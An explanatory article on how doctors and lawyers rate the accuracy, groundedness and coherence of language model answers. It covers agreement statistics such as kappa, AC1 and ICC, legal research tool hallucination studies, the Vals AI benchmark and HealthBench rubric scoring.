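# Human evaluation of the accuracy and coherence of language model answers in high-stakes fields

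## How people rate language model answers, and how agreement is measured

In human evaluation of language models, people read the text a model produces and judge how good it is. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek run on these models. Many people now ask them medical and legal questions, and a bad answer in either field can do lasting damage. Researchers therefore ask doctors, lawyers and sometimes laypeople to rate samples of answers, and these ratings make up much of the evidence on whether people should rely on a system.

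A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but nobody can list in advance every good and bad answer to an open question, such as whether to stop blood pressure tablets during a stomach bug. For open questions, automatic measures instead compare the model's text with a reference text that a person wrote. BLEU, designed for translation, and ROUGE, designed for summaries, both count overlapping words and phrases. But "stop taking the tablets" and "do not stop taking the tablets" overlap almost completely, even though they give opposite advice. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, concluded that such metrics cannot assess the accuracy and clinical usefulness that healthcare needs, and expected human assessment to remain the gold standard for the near future.

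A rater's verdict is still an opinion. Without an agreed answer key, another qualified person might give a different verdict, and two raters who agree might both be wrong.

### What raters look for

In an invented example, an adult with a fever asks a language model how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) to take. A sound answer might be, "Take one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day, at least four hours apart. Do not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol, so count those too." The answer cites a health service leaflet that gives the same advice.

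Factual accuracy is whether what an answer states is true, judged against the world or an agreed authority. The example answer would fail on accuracy if "eight" were changed to "twelve". Groundedness is whether the source an answer cites supports what it says. With "eight" left in place, every sentence of the example answer would be true, but the answer would fail on groundedness if it cited a leaflet about ibuprofen. An answer can also be grounded but false if it faithfully repeats an outdated leaflet.

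If the citation were correct but the first sentence instead read "Take two tablets every four hours, day and night," the daily dose would be twelve tablets, while the limit in the next sentence is eight. The answer would fail on coherence, meaning that its parts do not fit together. A rater could catch this with arithmetic alone but would need a reference book to learn which sentence is wrong.

The last version is the original answer without the warning about cold and flu remedies. Everything in it is true, supported and consistent, but a patient who is also taking a flu remedy may overdose. This fault is an omission, which means that the answer leaves out something important it should have included. Omissions are probably the easiest of these faults to miss, because nothing in the text shows that something is missing. To notice one, the rater has to know already what the answer should include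 or be given a list.

Real answers fail in the same ways. For *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (2026), Yu, Huang and colleagues asked each of six chatbots the same 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease (kidney damage caused by diabetes) between 24 June and 12 July 2026. Kimi K2.6 wrote that confirming persistent protein in the urine takes "greater than 3 out of 3 tests", which is impossible. Doubao set daily fluid limits by disease stage, some as low as 600 to 800 mL, without establishing the patient's urine output, swelling, heart failure or dialysis needs. A panel of five clinicians classed 30 of the 252 answers as potentially unsafe. The most common fault, in nine of the 30, was incomplete information about a medicine's purpose, monitoring or side effects.

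Many rating scales combine accuracy and completeness in a single score. In *Evaluation of the accuracy of large language models* (2025), two bone cancer specialists gave four points to a comprehensive answer, three to a correct but incomplete one, two to one that mixed correct with incorrect or outdated material, and one to a completely wrong answer. A model whose answers are always correct but incomplete averages three on this scale, as does a model that gives comprehensive answers half the time and partly wrong ones the other half. The average does not distinguish between these models, though the difference would matter to a hospital buying one.

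### How researchers collect the ratings

Raters most often score answers on a five-point scale. On Yu and colleagues' accuracy scale, 1 meant substantially inaccurate, misleading or potentially harmful, 3 meant plausible but clinically limited, and 5 meant complete or nearly complete agreement with clinical standards. Such a scale records degrees of quality, but the boundary between a 3 and a 4 is somewhat vague.

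Yes/no criteria measure something narrower. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted an answer as unsafe if it advised a change of treatment without a clinician's authorisation, played down severe symptoms or failed to urge prompt medical review, recommended unproven therapies in place of standard care, or offered a diagnosis without a disclaimer. Different people can apply a list like this in much the same way, but it doesn't distinguish a mildly risky answer from a lethal one.

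In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This avoids having to define what each score on a rating scale means. But the comparison only ranks the answers, and the better one can still be wrong. Whichever format they choose, researchers must also decide whether people rate whole answers, sentences or single claims.

It is good practice to hide the source of the answers from raters, because their expectations of it may bias their scores. In the Hong Kong study, a research assistant removed model names and characteristic formatting, shuffled the answers and sent them out as plain text. The bone cancer researchers also concealed whether an answer came from a first or a repeated run. Blinding can, however, remove information that raters need. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*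 (2026), a study of bone stress injuries, deleted the reference lists so that experts would not recognise the model, but experts cannot rate groundedness without seeing the references.

Studies need a rule for handling disagreement between raters. In *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of OpenBioLLM in neurology* (2025), two doctors rated the answers independently, discussed their differences with a third assessor, and settled on one rating per answer. Yu and colleagues took the majority of five votes on safety and the mean of five scores on everything else. The Hong Kong panel reached its safety verdicts by discussion from the start. Discussion helps when one rater has overlooked a line, but it also gives more influence to whoever argues best. If the group records only its joint verdict, nobody can tell later how far the members differed. The neurology researchers avoided this problem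 by reporting a measure of agreement between the two doctors along with the settled ratings.

### Agreement on yes/no verdicts

The obvious measure is the share of answers on which two raters agree. It flatters raters who pass nearly everything, because they would agree most of the time even if they paid no attention. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

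Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the two raters agree, p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each rater passes, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both passed answers at random at those rates. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at the level expected by chance. Many papers describe kappa in words using a scale by Landis and Koch. On this scale, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out, values up to 0.20 are "slight", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary.

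Suppose two clinicians check 100 answers. Each passes 95, and they agree on 92. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. This counts as "slight" agreement, even though the clinicians agreed on 92% of the answers. If each had passed only half of the answers, the same 92% agreement would have produced a kappa of 0.84.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once one of the two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases, and language model answers often pass at far higher rates. In an extreme example from *Generating occlusion clinical cases with large language models* (2026), raters gave Claude the top mark for clinical accuracy in 107 of 108 ratings, two for each of 54 dental cases. If the same two people rated every case, they agreed in 53 of the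 54 cases on whether the case deserved the top mark, but kappa for that judgment is exactly zero.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of p₁ and p₂

The chance agreement used in AC1 cannot exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as the verdicts become more lopsided. For the 100 answers above, it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.91. The two coefficients are equal when raters pass half of the answers.

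Some researchers now choose AC1 for this reason. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (2026), a rheumatology study, used it to compare a model's sorting of user comments with a physician's, because several of the categories were very unevenly filled. The choice is less clear when the purpose is to catch dangerous answers. In the example, both clinicians passed 91 answers, both failed one, and they split on eight, so they agreed on only one of the nine answers that at least one of them failed. The coefficient of 0.16 fairly describes how well they agree on which answers are bad, while the AC1 of 0.91 fairly describes how often their verdicts match. The four underlying counts would be more informative than either coefficient and fit on one line.

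The same ratings can also get different labels depending on the statistic used. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same data. On the Landis and Koch scale, these values would be "moderate" and "substantial" agreement. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, consider it inappropriate to apply the Landis and Koch labels to AC1. They add that kappa depends so heavily on the mix of cases that researchers can compare its values between studies only in broad terms.

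### Agreement on scores

In its basic form kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. For numerical scores most researchers turn to the intraclass correlation (ICC). It starts from the idea that any single score adds up from an overall average, the quality of the answer, the leniency or severity of the rater, and leftover error. Each of the last three contributes some variance, and the ICC is the answers' share of the total:

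ICC for one rater = σ²(answers) / [σ²(answers) + σ²(raters) + σ²(error)]

If a study averages the scores of k raters, the answers' variance stays as it was while the other two terms shrink to 1/k of their size. The reliability of the average follows directly from that of a single rater, by a result about lengthening tests that dates from 1910, the Spearman-Brown formula:

ICC for the mean of k raters = k × ICC₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁]

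The five raters in the kidney disease study were clinicians with more than five years' experience in nephrology, endocrinology or diabetes care. They had 90 minutes of training, then practised on 30 answers to other questions and discussed any on which their safety verdicts differed or their accuracy scores were two or more points apart. Each then rated all 252 answers alone. For accuracy, the ICC was 0.647 for one rater and 0.902 for the mean of five. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same value for five raters: 5 × 0.647 / (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 0.902.

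So the higher figure adds no evidence about the raters. It is the right one for Yu and colleagues' comparison because they ranked the chatbots on averages of five scores. For a clinic that plans to have one nurse check each answer, the relevant figure is 0.647, which implies that about a third of the variation in one rater's scores comes from the rater and from error. On the yes/no question of safety, the same five raters had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.854.

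Averaging ratings does not always make them reliable enough. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026), the ICC for accuracy was 0.250 for one rater and 0.500 for the mean of three, and the figures for patient safety were nearly identical. By the formula, the study would have needed nine such specialists to reach 0.75, the level that Yu and colleagues counted as acceptable, and few studies could recruit that many.

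The ICC depends partly on how much the answers differ, so a low value does not always mean careless raters. Suppose that leniency and error together contribute a variance of 0.3. If the answers range from very poor to excellent, with a variance of 0.6, the ICC is 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. If all the answers are fairly good, with a variance of 0.1, the ICC drops to 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, although the raters are as precise as before.

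For their Hong Kong study, An and colleagues put 25 questions from cancer survivors to four chatbots in March 2026, in English and in Traditional Chinese: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the local HK Chat-0.6.2. Two family physicians, two oncologists and a nurse scored each answer for "clinical utility" from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for their scores was 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.47. An and colleagues do not state whether that is the reliability of one rater or of the mean of all five. If it is for one rater, the mean of five would have a reliability of about 0.65, and if it is for the mean, a single rater's would be about 0.07. Geijer and colleagues warn that an ICC reported without its settings is impossible to understand.

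Agreement was much higher in the same study when an independent clinical researcher, who did not know the panel's verdicts, applied the panel's safety rules to all 250 answers (the 200 original ones and 50 more that Gemini produced with an improved prompt). The researcher and the panel agreed on 248 of them, for a kappa of 0.94.

The ICC and the kappa measure different kinds of agreement, so they don't show that clinicians agree about safety and disagree about usefulness. The ICC measures agreement among five people who each scored alone, whereas the kappa measures one person's agreement with a decision that five people had reached through discussion. Nobody recorded how the five would have voted on safety separately. The kappa of 0.94 does show that an outsider could use the written rules to reach the panel's verdicts, which is useful to know and too uncommon.

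The tasks differed as well. For full marks on clinical utility, an answer had to be factually correct, include a safety warning where one was due and fit Hong Kong's health system. Two clinicians can see the same strengths and gaps in an answer and weigh them differently. Under the safety rules, raters only had to check whether a listed fault was present. The chatbots' average utility scores were also close together, ranging from 3.61 to 3.99 in English and from 3.84 to 4.21 in Chinese. In the kidney study, medians ranged from 3.60 for Doubao to 4.80 for ChatGPT-5.5, so its raters had larger differences to agree on. An and colleagues caution against reading too much into the ranking of individual models.

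Their kappa also shows that the paradox has limits. The panel judged 230 of the 250 answers (92%) safe, a split uneven enough to lower kappa. Kappa stayed high because the outsider and the panel marked nearly the same few answers as unsafe. A high kappa is harder to reach when so few answers are unsafe, but raters who recognise those answers can still reach it.

### Raters who agree and are all wrong

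All of these coefficients measure reliability, which is the consistency of the ratings. Validity is whether a rating measures what it is meant to measure, and Geijer and colleagues point out that testing it requires a criterion from outside the ratings.

Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Suppose a medical society changed its advice on a drug last month, and a chatbot with access to the new guideline answers correctly, but five specialists who trained on the old one all mark the answer as wrong. Adding raters from the same background would not help, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. The ICC can even rise, because when all the raters misjudge an answer in the same direction, the calculation counts their shared error as a real difference between that answer and the others.

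Training and calibrating raters makes them agree more, even if the standard they are taught is wrong. Before scoring, Yu and colleagues wrote a framework for each question from current kidney and diabetes guidelines, listing the essential content and the errors that would matter. This was sensible and makes their accuracy scores much easier to interpret, but it also means the five raters were not independent sources of evidence on what is true. If a framework had left out a drug interaction, all five might have passed an answer that ignored it. Their agreement is evidence that the answers match the guidelines as the team read them. Whether the answers are right for patients also depends on the quality of the guidelines and of that reading.

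If ratings are so unreliable that they mostly reflect who did the scoring, they cannot be very accurate. Still, some disagreement is informative. An and colleagues describe clinical utility as partly a matter of values, and forcing five clinicians to agree on one number could hide a real difference of professional opinion. To test the scale's validity, they propose checking statistically whether correctness, safety, local usefulness and communication behave as separate qualities. They also propose recruiting cancer survivors and comparing the ratings with what the survivors understand and do.

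### How studies are run in practice

Few published studies meet the standard of the kidney disease paper. Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 studies in which people evaluated language models in healthcare. Only 41 (29%) reported blinding their raters, 20 did not blind them, and 80 did not report whether they had. Five studies reported Cohen's kappa and three reported the ICC. Even allowing for other coefficients, readers often seem unable to tell whether a second panel would have given similar scores. The median number of raters was two in studies of clinical decision support, where errors may reach patients most directly. Tam and colleagues suggest that qualified raters are harder to find and more expensive in this area.

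Tam and colleagues used the review to build a framework called QUEST, after the initials of its five headings. These cover the quality of the information, how well the model understands the question and reasons about it, its expression (clarity and empathy), safety, and users' trust in it. The headings contain 17 qualities, with definitions and sample questions. A team first decides what the model is for, who will use it and what would count as success, then trains its raters, tries out the guidelines on a subset of the answers and measures agreement. If agreement is too low, the team revises the guidelines, retrains the raters and tries again until agreement is high enough, for instance a kappa of 0.7. They recommend at least 130 answers and six raters for clinical uses, and 100 answers and four raters for education.

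Some researchers have used QUEST, including those in the bone stress injury study, who took their rating dimensions from it. A team that followed it would do better than most, but some of its details are open to question. Its sample sizes come from the upper range of those in earlier studies, not from a calculation of what a safety claim requires. If raters find no unsafe answers among 130, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. Because of the kappa paradox, raters who each pass 95% of answers would have to agree on just over 97% of them to reach the target of 0.7. Agreement after several rounds of retraining shows that these raters have learned to apply these guidelines, which is weaker evidence than agreement between raters who had not trained together.

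The definitions also sometimes overlap. QUEST lists omission under accuracy, but it has a separate quality, comprehensiveness, for whether an answer is complete. Its "agreement" quality combines accuracy with coherence, because it covers both whether an answer fits established facts and whether it contradicts itself.

Two years later, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, found similar weaknesses in 71 studies published up to July 2025. In their tables, 47 of the 71 studies used five or fewer raters, and 22 of those 47 used only one or two. In 51 studies, every rater was a clinician from the same specialty, which ensures expertise but leaves a panel open to the shared errors described above. The studies usually used five-point scales and rubrics that the researchers had written themselves. Yang, Ko and Woo classed only two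 studies as relying on a validated questionnaire.

Yang and colleagues grouped the qualities that raters judged into six categories: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Raters judged factual correctness in 45 studies, the validity of evidence and sources (the closest quality to groundedness) in ten, and internal consistency, meaning freedom from self-contradiction, in six. The published studies therefore provide much more evidence about the accuracy of answers than about their coherence.

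Studies often used the same word for different qualities. "Usefulness" meant relevance in some studies, completeness in others and clarity in others, so average usefulness scores of 4.2 in one paper and 3.8 in another may not measure the same quality. Five studies did not define their criteria. The problems researchers reported included raters who interpreted the same criterion differently, could not distinguish neighbouring points on a scale, or had too little training.

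Yang and colleagues also noticed that some panels were judging things outside their expertise. In several studies, clinicians rated how understandable or empathetic an answer would be to patients. Specialists are well placed to find a wrong dose, but frightened people with little medical knowledge should judge whether they would follow the advice. Most of the panels included no such people.

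## Lawyers checking legal research tools

Lawyers who rate a legal research tool know the work well and can check the tool's claims against published cases and statutes. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial tools on 202 legal questions in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. The vendors had advertised this as a way to avoid hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up false information. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no database to search.

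Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, 70 concerned law that had recently changed or differed between courts, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as the year of a decision. The researchers registered the questions publicly before testing, so they could not keep only those that made the tools look bad. They reworded a few afterwards, but leaving these out lowers each hallucination rate by only one to four percentage points.

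### From labels to outcomes

A labeller first decides whether an answer is correct, incorrect or a refusal. One false statement makes the whole answer incorrect, even if that statement is irrelevant to the question. An irrelevant answer counts as a refusal. The labeller then checks the citations in correct answers only. An answer is grounded if the sources it cites support its main legal claims, misgrounded if a source does not support the claim it is cited for, and ungrounded if a main claim has no citation.

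Magesh and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. It does, under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
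| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Not assessed | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not assessed | Incomplete |

"Hallucinated" covers both false statements of law and true statements that cite the wrong source. An uncited answer counts only as incomplete, because it makes no false claim about a source. The test of groundedness is also stricter than the usual one in computer science, which requires only that an answer be faithful to the documents the system retrieved. A faithful summary of a retrieved case from the wrong jurisdiction would pass the usual test but is misgrounded here.

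One of three labellers coded each answer. A fourth then recoded a random sample of 48, spread across the tools and question types, using only the written criteria. This labeller did not see the first labels or talk to the other three. The outcomes matched for 41 of the 48 (85.4%), with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77.

With so few answers, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 73% to 93%. If chance agreement is held fixed, the interval for kappa is roughly 0.57 to 0.89, which spans "moderate" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. The article does not report which labels the seven disagreements involved. A disagreement between "accurate" and "hallucinated" would matter much more than one between "accurate" and "incomplete".

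Random labelling errors that affect all the tools equally tend to shrink the differences between them, so they are unlikely to have produced the large gaps the study found. But a labeller's opinion of a particular product could have produced them, and the article does not mention hiding the products' names from the labellers.

### What the tools scored in 2024

The article's counts give these results for each set of 202 answers:

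| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but the rate for Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only a library of in-house articles, was that low because it didn't fully answer most questions. When it did answer fully, its answers were wrong or cited sources that didn't support them nearly as often as GPT-4's.

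These figures describe older versions of the tools. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study predates both LexisNexis's Protégé and Thomson Reuters' current CoCounsel. Both companies disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had shown a lower rate. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertising suggested, and even the lowest rate, 17%, showed that it had not. Because the questions were difficult, the figures are not estimates for everyday use.

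The rates also depend on the coding rules. Labellers could mark an answer as partly correct, but the researchers merged this label with "correct" in the analysis. For example, an answer saying that Californian police must generally tell drivers why they were stopped would count as correct even if it didn't mention the state law that requires this. Some of the "accurate" answers may therefore have left out things a lawyer needed.

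It is much less lenient about long answers, because a single error fails the whole answer and every additional sentence is another chance to make one. Leaving out refusals, Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI 219. If Lexis+ AI had made errors at the same rate per word but written as much as Westlaw's tool, its 21% in the last column would have risen to about 31%. On this rough calculation, length accounts for a little under half of the gap between the two products. A lawyer who has to check every sentence may reasonably count the extra length as a fault, but the extra length does not mean that each sentence is less reliable.

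The wording of a refusal could affect how it was scored. On false-premise questions, "I cannot find any information on this topic" counted as correct, while "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" counted as a refusal. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 20 of these 22 questions. If all 20 had counted as correct, its accuracy would have been 30% instead of 20%.

### Real cases that do not support the claim

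A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up and finding nothing. A misgrounded citation is harder to catch because the case exists but doesn't support the tool's claim. The lawyer has to read the case, separate what the court decided from what one side argued, check that no later court has overruled it, and compare the result with the claim. If the claim happens to be true, the claim itself will give the lawyer no reason to check the citation.

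In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held. In another, Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had found the same problem in both companies' tools. The defender gave the example of a question about temporary insanity in Missouri, where the cited case did not support the AI assistant's claim.

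These errors are also harder for software to detect. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added some case misstatements that language models had produced, and tested whether AI systems could find them. Their best system, GPT-5 with search tools, reliably detected citations to non-existent cases. It caught 83.2% of the citations that misrepresented a case's content and only 52.8% of those that pointed to the wrong page. Its overall scores imply that only about four in ten of the citations it flagged were actually wrong.

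Liu and colleagues also asked eight successive ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The researchers call these figures a lower bound because they did not count citations to real cases that do not support the claim being made.

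Courts now see both kinds of error. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in briefs that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. All the authorities were real, but the court held that this did not excuse the lawyer. One public tracker, cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. This count can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many errors went unnoticed.

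### The Vals study and its lawyer baseline

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared AI tools with lawyers in *VLAIR*, a legal research study published in October 2025. Magesh and colleagues did not make that comparison. In July 2025, Vals AI put about 200 US legal questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms supplied the questions, along with reference answers and sources. Lawyers from one US firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI.

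Graders scored accuracy and authoritativeness from 0 to 3, and appropriateness from 0 to 2. Authoritativeness meant that the answer cited valid, relevant and strong sources, and appropriateness meant that it was clear enough to send to a colleague or client. Accuracy made up 50% of the total score, authoritativeness 40% and appropriateness 10%. The AI products totalled between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81% and the lawyers 71%, according to the legal technology site LawSites.

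As with the scale in the bone cancer study, an average accuracy score of 80% could reflect either some completely wrong answers or many minor faults. The weighting penalizes misgrounding far less than Magesh and colleagues did. If an answer stated the law correctly and clearly but included some of the expected citations alongside others that didn't support it, it would get full marks for accuracy and appropriateness and one point out of three for authoritativeness, for a total of 73%. That is above the lawyers' average, yet the same answer could count as a hallucination under the 2024 scheme.

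The graders were lawyers and law librarians. Vals AI hid the source of each answer from them by removing identifying details, including links to the vendors' own databases. The answers written by lawyers tended to be shorter, however, so graders may have recognised some of them. At least two people graded each answer, and Vals AI averaged their scores and sent any zero to a third person. The report does not state how closely the graders agreed. Each grader scored every answer to a given question, so a harsh grader would have marked down both the lawyers' answers and the products' answers. One result is concerning, though, because the graders gave ChatGPT an average of half a point on a question about campaign contribution limits that it did not attempt, "for unknown reasons" according to the report.

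The lawyer baseline probably understates what a law firm can do. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that the lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send weak answers back. They spent an average of about 23 minutes on each question. The graders compared every answer with a detailed reference answer, which favoured the longer answers that AI products tend to write. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission regulates nonprofit organisations, the lawyers gave a brief reply that left out the exceptions and scored 18%, while the products scored between 80% and 100%. Yet the lawyers had fewer zero scores overall. A short answer that needs a follow-up question may be less of a problem for a client than a detailed one that is wrong.

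Some of the published margins are also inconsistent. Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 percentage points, and that the lawyers won by an average of nine points on the questions where they did better. From these figures, the products' overall lead should be about 21 points, but the totals, which are safer to quote, show a lead of only five to nine.

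### The vendors who were missing

The study left out the research tools that most US lawyers use. Vals AI published its first report, on tasks such as summarising documents, in February 2025. At the time, Legaltech Hub expected the research study to cover all the same vendors and add Lexis+ AI (*Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms*). But LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools.

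Vals AI allows any vendor to withdraw before publication. This probably persuades some companies to take part, but it also makes the published results a selected sample. Suppose that several products are equally good, with a true score of 75%, and that chance moves each measured score up or down by about three points. If every vendor that scores below 75% withdraws, the remaining products will average about 77.4%, although they are no better than the others. Neither LawSites nor Artificial Lawyer reports whether vLex had seen its scores before it withdrew, so outsiders cannot tell whether low scores were the reason. The results still show how the four remaining products did on these questions, but they are poor evidence about legal AI tools in general and no evidence about Westlaw or Lexis. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

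Magesh and colleagues needed access from vendors but did not give them a veto. Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test Westlaw's tool and granted access only after the researchers had released their first results, so they tested it a month after the other tools.

### Evaluations from 2026

The companies that stayed out of the Vals study have since published more about their own products. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test by Thomson Reuters, Alexander's employer, in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 tasks. The tasks would take a lawyer an estimated six hours each on average, and the tool finished each in under eight minutes. On nearly 40% of the tasks, the attorneys preferred its work to the expert-written reference answer.

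This is an impressive result on much more realistic work than single questions. But Alexander does not say how the tool did on the other 60% or so, where its work might have been as good as the reference or seriously wrong. Alexander also gives no hallucination rate, number of reviewers or measure of their agreement. The test does separate invented authorities from misattributed ones, and sources that partly support a claim from those that do not support it at all. Published counts for these categories would show whether the problems of 2024 have gone away.

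*Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) describes a second Thomson Reuters test, which used 53 research questions written by the company's experts. Language models scored the answers for completeness and for "factuality", which here means groundedness. Hron and Schwarz say that the company calibrated these scores against its experts' scores, but they do not report how closely the two matched. They conclude that the company's model does better with access to Westlaw and Practical Law than leading general models do with the open web, but this comparison tests the databases as much as the models.

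Independent results from 2026 mostly concern general models. On 28 October, Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first, with 75.44% on 262 expert-written questions about US immigration law. That ranking would not help a firm choose between Westlaw and Lexis, because the benchmark does not test research tools like theirs.

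## Physicians grading health answers with rubrics: HealthBench

Unlike legal citations, which a lawyer can check against the published case, many health answers have no record to be checked against, and two good doctors may answer the same question differently. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians listed in advance what an answer to each question should and should not contain. A language model then checks each new answer against their list, so testing another model takes no further work from the physicians.

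HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from a member of the public or a health professional, which the tested model must answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, a language model generated most of the conversations from lists that physicians supplied. The developers then filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and consistency. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics. The scenarios cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, counts 48,562 rubric criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

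According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public re-implementation of the test, 39% of the criteria assess completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context (such as asking for missing details), 8% communication and 4% instruction following. Coherence is not a separate category, so an answer that contradicts itself loses points only if a criterion covers the contradiction.

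Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" describe behaviour that matters in many conversations, such as recognising an emergency and sending the person to hospital. Several physicians validated each consensus criterion, and these criteria apply to 3,671 of the conversations.

### Scoring one answer

Each criterion carries a weight between −10 and +10 points. The grader decides only whether the answer meets it. The score for a conversation, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out, is:

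score = points of all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

In an invented example, a person who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has been vomiting since last night and asks whether to keep taking it. The model replies, "Vomiting can dehydrate you, and lisinopril can then lower your blood pressure too far and strain your kidneys. Ring your doctor or pharmacist today and ask about pausing it. Take small sips of water, and take ibuprofen if you ache."

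| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the risk of low blood pressure or kidney damage | +6 | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist about pausing the tablets | +8 | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care, such as fainting | +7 | No |
| Asks which other medicines the person takes | +5 | No |
| Recommends ibuprofen or a similar painkiller | −9 | Yes |
| Tells the person to double the next dose | −10 | No |

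The answer earns 6 + 8 − 9 = 5 points out of a possible 26, a score of 0.19. Without the ibuprofen, which can injure the kidneys of a dehydrated person on lisinopril, it would have scored 14/26, or 0.54. A longer answer that kept the ibuprofen but added the urgent symptoms and the question about other medicines would have scored 17/26, or 0.65, which is higher than the shorter answer without the dangerous advice.

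Some newer benchmarks limit this kind of compensation. ClinConsensus uses 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, presumably including both versions that recommend ibuprofen.

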